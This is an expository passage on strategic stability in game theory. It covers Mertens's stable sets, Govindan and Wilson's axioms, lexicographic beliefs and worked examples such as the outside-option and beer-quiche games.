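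In the game above, the minimal set consists of (Top, Left) and (Top, Right). Player 2 chooses Left if player 1 trembles towards Middle more often than towards Bottom, and Right if Bottom is the more frequent mistake, so the two members together cover every case. Neither is subgame perfect in the tree where rejecting Top leads to matching pennies, so this definition does not satisfy backward induction.

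Kohlberg and Mertens also considered sets that survive larger classes of perturbations, including all small changes in payoffs. A set that survives restricting each player to any nearby polyhedron of fully mixed strategies contains a proper equilibrium, but it may also contain inadmissible equilibria. None of their three definitions guaranteed both admissibility and backward induction. In two papers, published in 1989 and 1991, Mertens gave a definition that guarantees both.

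To see what he changed, let x be Middle's share of player 1's total chance of a mistake. Player 2 chooses Right if x is below 1/2, chooses Left if it is above 1/2, and may mix in any way if it equals 1/2. The graph of q against x has two horizontal pieces joined by a vertical line. The minimal set uses only the horizontal pieces, while Mertens requires the whole connected graph.

The vertical line matters when the trembles depend on how player 2 plays. Under Myerson's rule for proper equilibrium, the less harmful mistake must be more frequent. Against Left, Bottom is less harmful, so x should be close to 0, but player 2 chooses Left only if x is at least 1/2. Against Right, x should be close to 1, but she chooses Right only if x is at most 1/2, so no point on the horizontal pieces satisfies the rule. Along the vertical line, the value of x that the rule prescribes falls from above 1/2 at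 q = 0 to below 1/2 at q = 1, so it must equal 1/2 somewhere. This happens at q = 1/2, the equilibrium that backward induction requires.

Mertens's definition ensures that a suitable point exists for every continuous rule of this kind. When applied to Myerson's rule, the definition implies that each of Mertens's stable sets contains a proper equilibrium, which is quasi-perfect in every game tree with the same normal form.

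The formal definition uses the following notation. Σ is the set of mixed-strategy profiles. A tremble is a vector η = δτ, where τ is in Σ and δ is between 0 and 1. In the perturbed game G(η), each player n must give every strategy s a probability of at least δτₙ(s). T_ε is the set of trembles with δ no greater than ε, and ∂T_ε is its boundary. E is the set of pairs (η, σ) such that σ is an equilibrium of G(η). For a subset X of E, X_ε is the part of X whose trembles lie in T_ε, ∂X_ε is the part whose trembles lie in ∂T_ε, and X₀ is the part with no tremble. In the version that Govindan and Wilson use, a set Σ* is stable if there is some X such that:

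1. Σ* consists of the profiles σ for which (0, σ) is in X.
2. For every neighbourhood V of X₀ in X, the set V without ∂X₁ has a connected component whose closure is also a neighbourhood of X₀ in X.
3. The projection from (X_ε, ∂X_ε) to (T_ε, ∂T_ε), which sends each pair (η, σ) to η, is essential in Čech cohomology with rational coefficients.

Condition 2 requires the graph to stay connected near the solution, even after we remove the trembles on the boundary. Condition 3, which comes from algebraic topology, roughly means that the equilibria in X, each counted as plus or minus one, add up to the same nonzero number for every typical small tremble. The equilibria therefore cannot all disappear as the tremble varies, so X cannot have the kind of gap that the two horizontal pieces leave.

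### A redundant strategy in the outside-option game

The outside-option game shows how much invariance can add to a refinement based on lexicographic beliefs. We add a strategy M for player 1 that plays Out with probability 3/4 and L with probability 1/4.

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| M | 2.25, 1.75 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| L | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| R | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Without M, the equilibrium (Out, r) is proper. Player 1 expects r and prefers R to L, so player 2's list is Out, R, L. With M, he expects 2 from Out, 1.5 from M, 1 from R and 0 from L, so her list must be Out, M, R, L. Against this list, her payoffs are (2, 1.75, 0, 1) from l and (2, 1.5, 3, 0) from r. She therefore chooses l, and (Out, r) is no longer proper.

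M leads to player 2's information set only when it selects L. Player 2 places M before R, so she also places L before R once she knows that player 1 did not choose Out, even though L itself comes last in her list. This holds whatever player 1 expects, because M gives him a higher payoff than R against both l and r. No equilibrium in which he stays out is proper in the enlarged game. The argument works for any positive weight on L below 1/2, not only 1/4, since every such mixture is better than R.

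In one tree with this normal form, even sequential equilibrium is enough. Player 1 first chooses whether to take Out, and if he doesn't, he chooses among M, L and R. He never plans to choose R at the second step, because M is better. If player 2 has to move, she must then believe that he chose L, so she chooses l.

This is the conclusion of the forward-induction argument, but the derivation requires no assumption about what player 1 meant to communicate by giving up a sure payoff of 2. Respect for preferences requires player 2 to compare R with a deviation that was already available and would lose player 1 less. When R and L were the only deviations considered, the comparison depended on whether player 1 expected l or r.

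Someone could object that M changes the game, since it lets player 1 commit to a coin toss after declining to take Out at once. Govindan and Wilson acknowledge that such a commitment seems strange in a theory that rejects equilibria for relying on commitments absent from the tree. They still find the case for invariance "entirely convincing", because a player who can randomise already has the mixture available, and giving it a new label should not affect a rational choice. A theorist who thinks the order of moves matters in itself will reject the argument at this point and can keep Out.

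### Stability as a condition on lists

M favours L over R, but a theorist could add other redundant strategies that favour R. The general test is to try every fully mixed strategy. For two-player games, Govindan and Wilson's 2006 paper turns this into an exact description of Kohlberg and Mertens's stability, without minimality, in terms of LPSs. A closed set of equilibria is stable if and only if, for every fully mixed profile τ, the players have lists with the following properties:

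- Level 0 is an equilibrium in the set, and each list has at least two levels.
- The last level of the list for each player's strategy gives positive weight to that player's part of τ. Any remaining weight goes to some other mixed strategy.
- Apart from τ itself, the lists contain only strategies that are lexicographically optimal against the list for the other player.

The lists for perfect equilibrium also eventually cover every strategy, but they need to work for only one τ, whereas a stable set must contain a suitable equilibrium for every τ.

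Suppose the critic's τ for player 1 gives Out, L and R probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. R is never optimal for player 1, so it can enter player 2's list of beliefs only through τ, which makes L four times as likely as R. At that level, l earns 0.4 from the two deviations and r earns 0.3. Any L at an earlier level would favour l too. Player 2 therefore has to choose l, which means Out is no longer optimal for player 1 and the whole Out family fails. The equilibrium (L, l) passes for every τ, because both players strictly prefer their strategies at level 0.

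The paper's main theorem derives such lists from invariance and a strong form of backward induction, which requires each sequence of trembles on actions to lead to some quasi-perfect equilibrium in the solution. Under these assumptions, every solution is stable in this sense, for any number of players. In the two-player proof, Govindan and Wilson add each player's part of τ as a redundant strategy, just as we added M. They let players tremble towards it with probability δ but allow a suboptimal pure strategy a probability of at most δ². As δ goes to zero, τ determines how the inferior strategies first appear in the list.

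They suggested that Govindan and Klumpp's polynomial method could extend the list description to more than two players, but did not work out the extension. They also thought lexicographic equilibria could plausibly characterise quasi-perfection, which would let an axiom refer directly to lists that respect preferences.

### Axioms for games with any number of players

Strong backward induction assumes robustness to every tremble. Govindan and Wilson (2025) assume much less. In their framework, a solution concept assigns to each finite game one or more solutions, each a closed and connected set of Nash equilibria, and must satisfy three axioms.

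**Backward induction** requires each solution to contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium of every game tree with the given normal form. Govindan and Wilson would have preferred sequential equilibrium, but their proof needs the stronger concept.

**Irrelevant dominated strategies** must not affect the solutions, but it is hard to say when a dominated strategy is irrelevant. In an example from Kohlberg and Mertens, player 1 has only one strategy, and player 2 gets 2 from either Left or Right. They then add a strategy that is strictly worse for player 1 and gives player 2 a payoff of a after Left and b after Right. Player 1 will never use it, but it makes Left player 2's only admissible choice if a is greater than b, and Right if b is greater. Kohlberg and Mertens therefore gave up the idea that adding dominated strategies should never matter.

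Govindan and Wilson keep a restricted version, which covers this example only when a equals b. In general, the new strategies must be weakly dominated and must leave the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. Each profile of the larger game that is close to the original strategies must also map to a profile of the original game in a way that preserves each player's ranking of his or her original strategies. Trembles in the larger game and the lexicographic beliefs they generate then correspond to trembles and beliefs in the original game.

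Adding **irrelevant players** must not change the solutions either. These are outsiders whose payoffs depend on the original players but who do not affect the strategic problem those players face. The solutions of the larger game, translated back into the original strategies, must be the same as those of the original game. This axiom also covers redundant strategies such as M.

In the beer-quiche game, a standard signalling game, a sender who is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1 has beer or quiche for breakfast. Strong senders prefer beer and weak ones prefer quiche. A receiver sees the breakfast and decides whether to fight, which benefits him only if the sender is weak. In one equilibrium, both types have quiche because the receiver would fight a beer drinker. This equilibrium is doubtful because the receiver must believe that a beer drinker is probably weak, although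 a weak sender could not gain by switching to beer.

If we treat the strong and weak senders as separate players, invariance and backward induction alone do not rule out this equilibrium, because nothing relates the speeds of the two senders' trembles. Govindan and Wilson relate them by adding two outsiders, who play this game.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Middle | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
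| Bottom | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |

The first outsider always plays Top. Middle would give the first outsider a payoff of 3 if the second outsider were certain to go Left, and Bottom would do the same if she were certain to go Right. She must therefore mix, which requires her to be indifferent, so she must consider a deviation to Middle exactly twice as likely as one to Bottom.

Suppose now that Middle switches the strong sender's breakfast to beer and Bottom switches the weak sender's. Govindan and Wilson also give the weak sender a slightly dominated strategy that changes the first outsider's move to Bottom and looks like beer to the receiver. This strategy lowers his payoff less than actually having beer, so it is his most likely deviation. Each such deviation also counts as Bottom, and the second outsider's belief limits Bottom to half the frequency of Middle. The receiver must therefore believe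 that a beer drinker is more likely to be strong, so he does not fight, and the strong sender switches to beer.

Govindan and Wilson prove that Mertens's stable sets satisfy all three axioms, and that if any other solution concept satisfies them, each of its solutions to a generic extensive-form game contains a stable set. Such a game has finitely many equilibrium outcomes, and all equilibria in a connected set lead to the same outcome. The axioms therefore select only outcomes that stable sets also produce.

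The proof turns a failure of stability into a failure of backward induction. If a solution contains no stable set, there is a continuous rule for choosing trembles that no nearby equilibrium obeys. The theorists add outsiders who act out this rule. Some of them report the relative probability of two actions. If the actions have probabilities a and b, an outsider who reports λ earns

2λa + 2(1 − λ)b − (λ² + (1 − λ)²)(a + b),

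which is highest at λ = a/(a + b), so honest reporting is optimal. Another outsider reads the reports and chooses the tremble that the rule prescribes, and one more tries to match that choice. A quasi-perfect equilibrium near the solution would give an equilibrium that obeys the rule, so there can't be one, and the solution violates the first axiom.

All three axioms are necessary for this result. Perfect equilibrium, for example, satisfies the two axioms on irrelevant additions but not backward induction. The outside-option game shows why the axiom on irrelevant players is needed. Suppose a solution concept selects stable sets everywhere except in this game and its extensions by irrelevant dominated strategies, where it also includes the Out family. It satisfies the other two axioms, but it excludes Out when player 1 first chooses between Out and entering, and then between L and R, even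 though this version of the game differs only by a duplicate strategy.

### Two players and more

Govindan and Wilson (2012), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection for Generic Two‐Player Games*, had reached a stronger conclusion for two players. They assumed admissibility, backward induction and a weaker axiom on embedding a game in a larger one, and proved that each solution of a generic game is itself a stable set. Without admissibility, the other assumptions imply only that each solution contains a stable set.

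Admissibility closes this gap in two-player games, where an equilibrium is admissible exactly when it is perfect, and every stable set is a connected component of the set of perfect equilibria. A connected solution that contains only admissible equilibria must therefore lie within one such component. If it also contains a stable set, that set is the whole component, so the solution and the stable set are the same. Not every such component is stable, and the Out family is an example of one that is not.

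With three or more players, an admissible equilibrium need not be perfect, and adding admissibility to the 2025 axioms does not improve the theorem. A solution might consist of a stable set plus other equilibria that no axiom removes. Govindan and Wilson reject requiring each solution to be as small as possible, because minimality is "devoid of any decision-theoretic meaning". A player has no reason to care whether the set could have been smaller.

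They would prefer to treat an equilibrium as an LPS. A solution would then be a connected set of lexicographic equilibria rather than just of strategy profiles, and each equilibrium would include what the players believe about deviations.

A small example shows how these two kinds of connectedness can differ. Players 1 and 2 each choose C, D or E and get 1 from C and 0 otherwise. Player 3 can pass, for a payoff of 0, or take a bet. The bet loses 3 if both of the others deviate from C in the same way, wins 5 if they deviate in different ways, and pays 0 if at most one deviates. Let u be the share of D in player 1's first level of deviations and v the share in player 2's. If they deviate independently, they do so in the same way with probability uv + (1 − u)(1 − v). Player 3 passes only if this is at least 5/8, which is equivalent to

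(u − 1/2)(v − 1/2) ≥ 1/16.

So u and v must both be well above 1/2 or both well below it. The profile in which players 1 and 2 choose C and player 3 passes therefore has two separate families of supporting beliefs. We cannot move continuously from one family to the other, because u would have to pass through 1/2, where player 3 strictly prefers to bet. This equilibrium is a single point, and so connected, in the space of strategy profiles, but the corresponding set of lexicographic equilibria is in two separate pieces.

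This cannot happen with two players. A player's expected payoff is then linear in the opponent's trembles, so if two trembles support the same strategy, every mixture of them does too. That may be partly why connected sets of profiles are enough in the two-player theorem.

Govindan and Wilson expect the lexicographic approach to be useful for extending their work to all finite games. They find it intuitively appealing but write that it "seems beset with technical problems". These include the questions about levels and topology discussed earlier. They doubt that CPSs are an adequate substitute outside generic games.

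### What a lexicographic theory would have to prove

First, every finite game would need to have at least one connected set of lexicographic equilibria that survives trembles in a sense at least as strong as Mertens's. The usual fixed-point arguments do not prove that such a set exists, because a lexicographically optimal choice can stop being optimal in the limit.

Invariance would need a separate proof. Adding M to the outside-option game lengthened player 2's list and reversed the order in which she considered L and R. Any definition based on lists must specify how a game's lists correspond to those of its enlargements, including enlargements with extra players. The definition cannot begin by deleting every level that looks redundant, because such levels matter in games with several opponents.

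The theory should also give Mertens's stable sets in generic two-player games, where the 2012 theorem already identifies the solutions. For the remaining games, it would need a proof, which nobody has given, that connectedness among lists makes the axioms exclude every equilibrium outside the stable set, as admissibility does with two players.

Tied payoffs also make Mertens's definition harder to justify. In a generic game tree, Govindan and Wilson can describe the perturbed equilibria by a space with the same dimension as the space of trembles. Condition 3 of the definition is then equivalent to the property that some point obeys every continuous rule. When payoffs tie, the dimensions usually differ, and the definition requires the graph to contain a part of the right dimension. Govindan and Wilson do not yet understand what principle of rational choice could justify this requirement. Ties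 also weaken the predictions. In a perfect-information game by Mertens that they cite, backward induction gives a single outcome, but the only stable set produces a continuum of outcomes.

### Other definitions of stability

Mertens's definition may not be the right target. Metastable sets, which Govindan and Wilson introduced earlier, keep the property about continuous rules and drop the requirement on dimension. They coincide with stable sets in generic extensive-form games and have many of the same properties elsewhere. However, they satisfy only weaker versions of two principles that follow from the axiom on irrelevant players. One of these, decomposition, requires the solutions of two unrelated games played together to be the products of their separate solutions. Govindan and Wilson suggest that metastability combined with their axiom might imply stability. They add that the right concept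 may lie between the two.

In *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, Hillas (1990) perturbed the players' best replies directly, instead of their strategies or payoffs. His definition satisfies all of Kohlberg and Mertens's requirements. *On the relation among some definitions of strategic stability* (2001) proves that Hillas's stability requirement is weaker than those in Mertens's definitions.

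The theory is clearest for essential components. A component is a maximal connected set of Nash equilibria, and its index is a whole number that measures its robustness. If the index is nonzero, every game with slightly different payoffs has an equilibrium near the component. Govindan and Wilson characterise components with a nonzero index using backward induction and stronger versions of the two axioms on irrelevant additions, which do not require beliefs in the larger game to correspond to beliefs in the original. In the example where player 1 has a single strategy, the stronger axiom applies for all values of a and b. The solutions must stay the same even when a dominated strategy gives player 2 a reason to prefer Left, so they can include inadmissible equilibria. Govindan and Wilson prefer stability because they regard admissibility as fundamental. They see fewer obstacles to extending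 the characterisation of essential components to all games, since these components are already defined by a fixed-point property.

All these definitions are difficult to apply because verifying stability requires an analyst to construct the graph of equilibria over all perturbed games and check its topology. For applied work, Govindan and Wilson recommend shortcuts such as eliminating dominated strategies, using forward induction, and testing the remaining connected sets of admissible equilibria against perturbations that suit the application.

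In 2024, Francesc Dilmé proposed sequentially stable outcomes, a concept that applies directly to the game tree. An outcome is sequentially stable if, for all sufficiently small trembles and changes in payoffs, some approximately perfect equilibrium leads to a nearby outcome. Every stable outcome is sequentially stable, but the converse fails because the test depends on how the theorist draws the tree.

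Suppose that in the outside-option game player 1 first chooses between Out and entering, and that after entry he chooses L or R while player 2 chooses l or r. After entry, (R, r) is a strict equilibrium, so small trembles and payoff changes do not disturb it. Player 1 stays out because entering would give him only about 1, so Out is sequentially stable. Now suppose player 1 instead chooses among Out, L and R in a single move. Trembles towards L can then be four times as frequent as those towards R, in which case player 2 gives L a probability of at least 0.8. This is above the threshold of 3/4, so player 2 chooses l. Out is therefore not sequentially stable in this tree, although the two trees differ only in a duplicate strategy.
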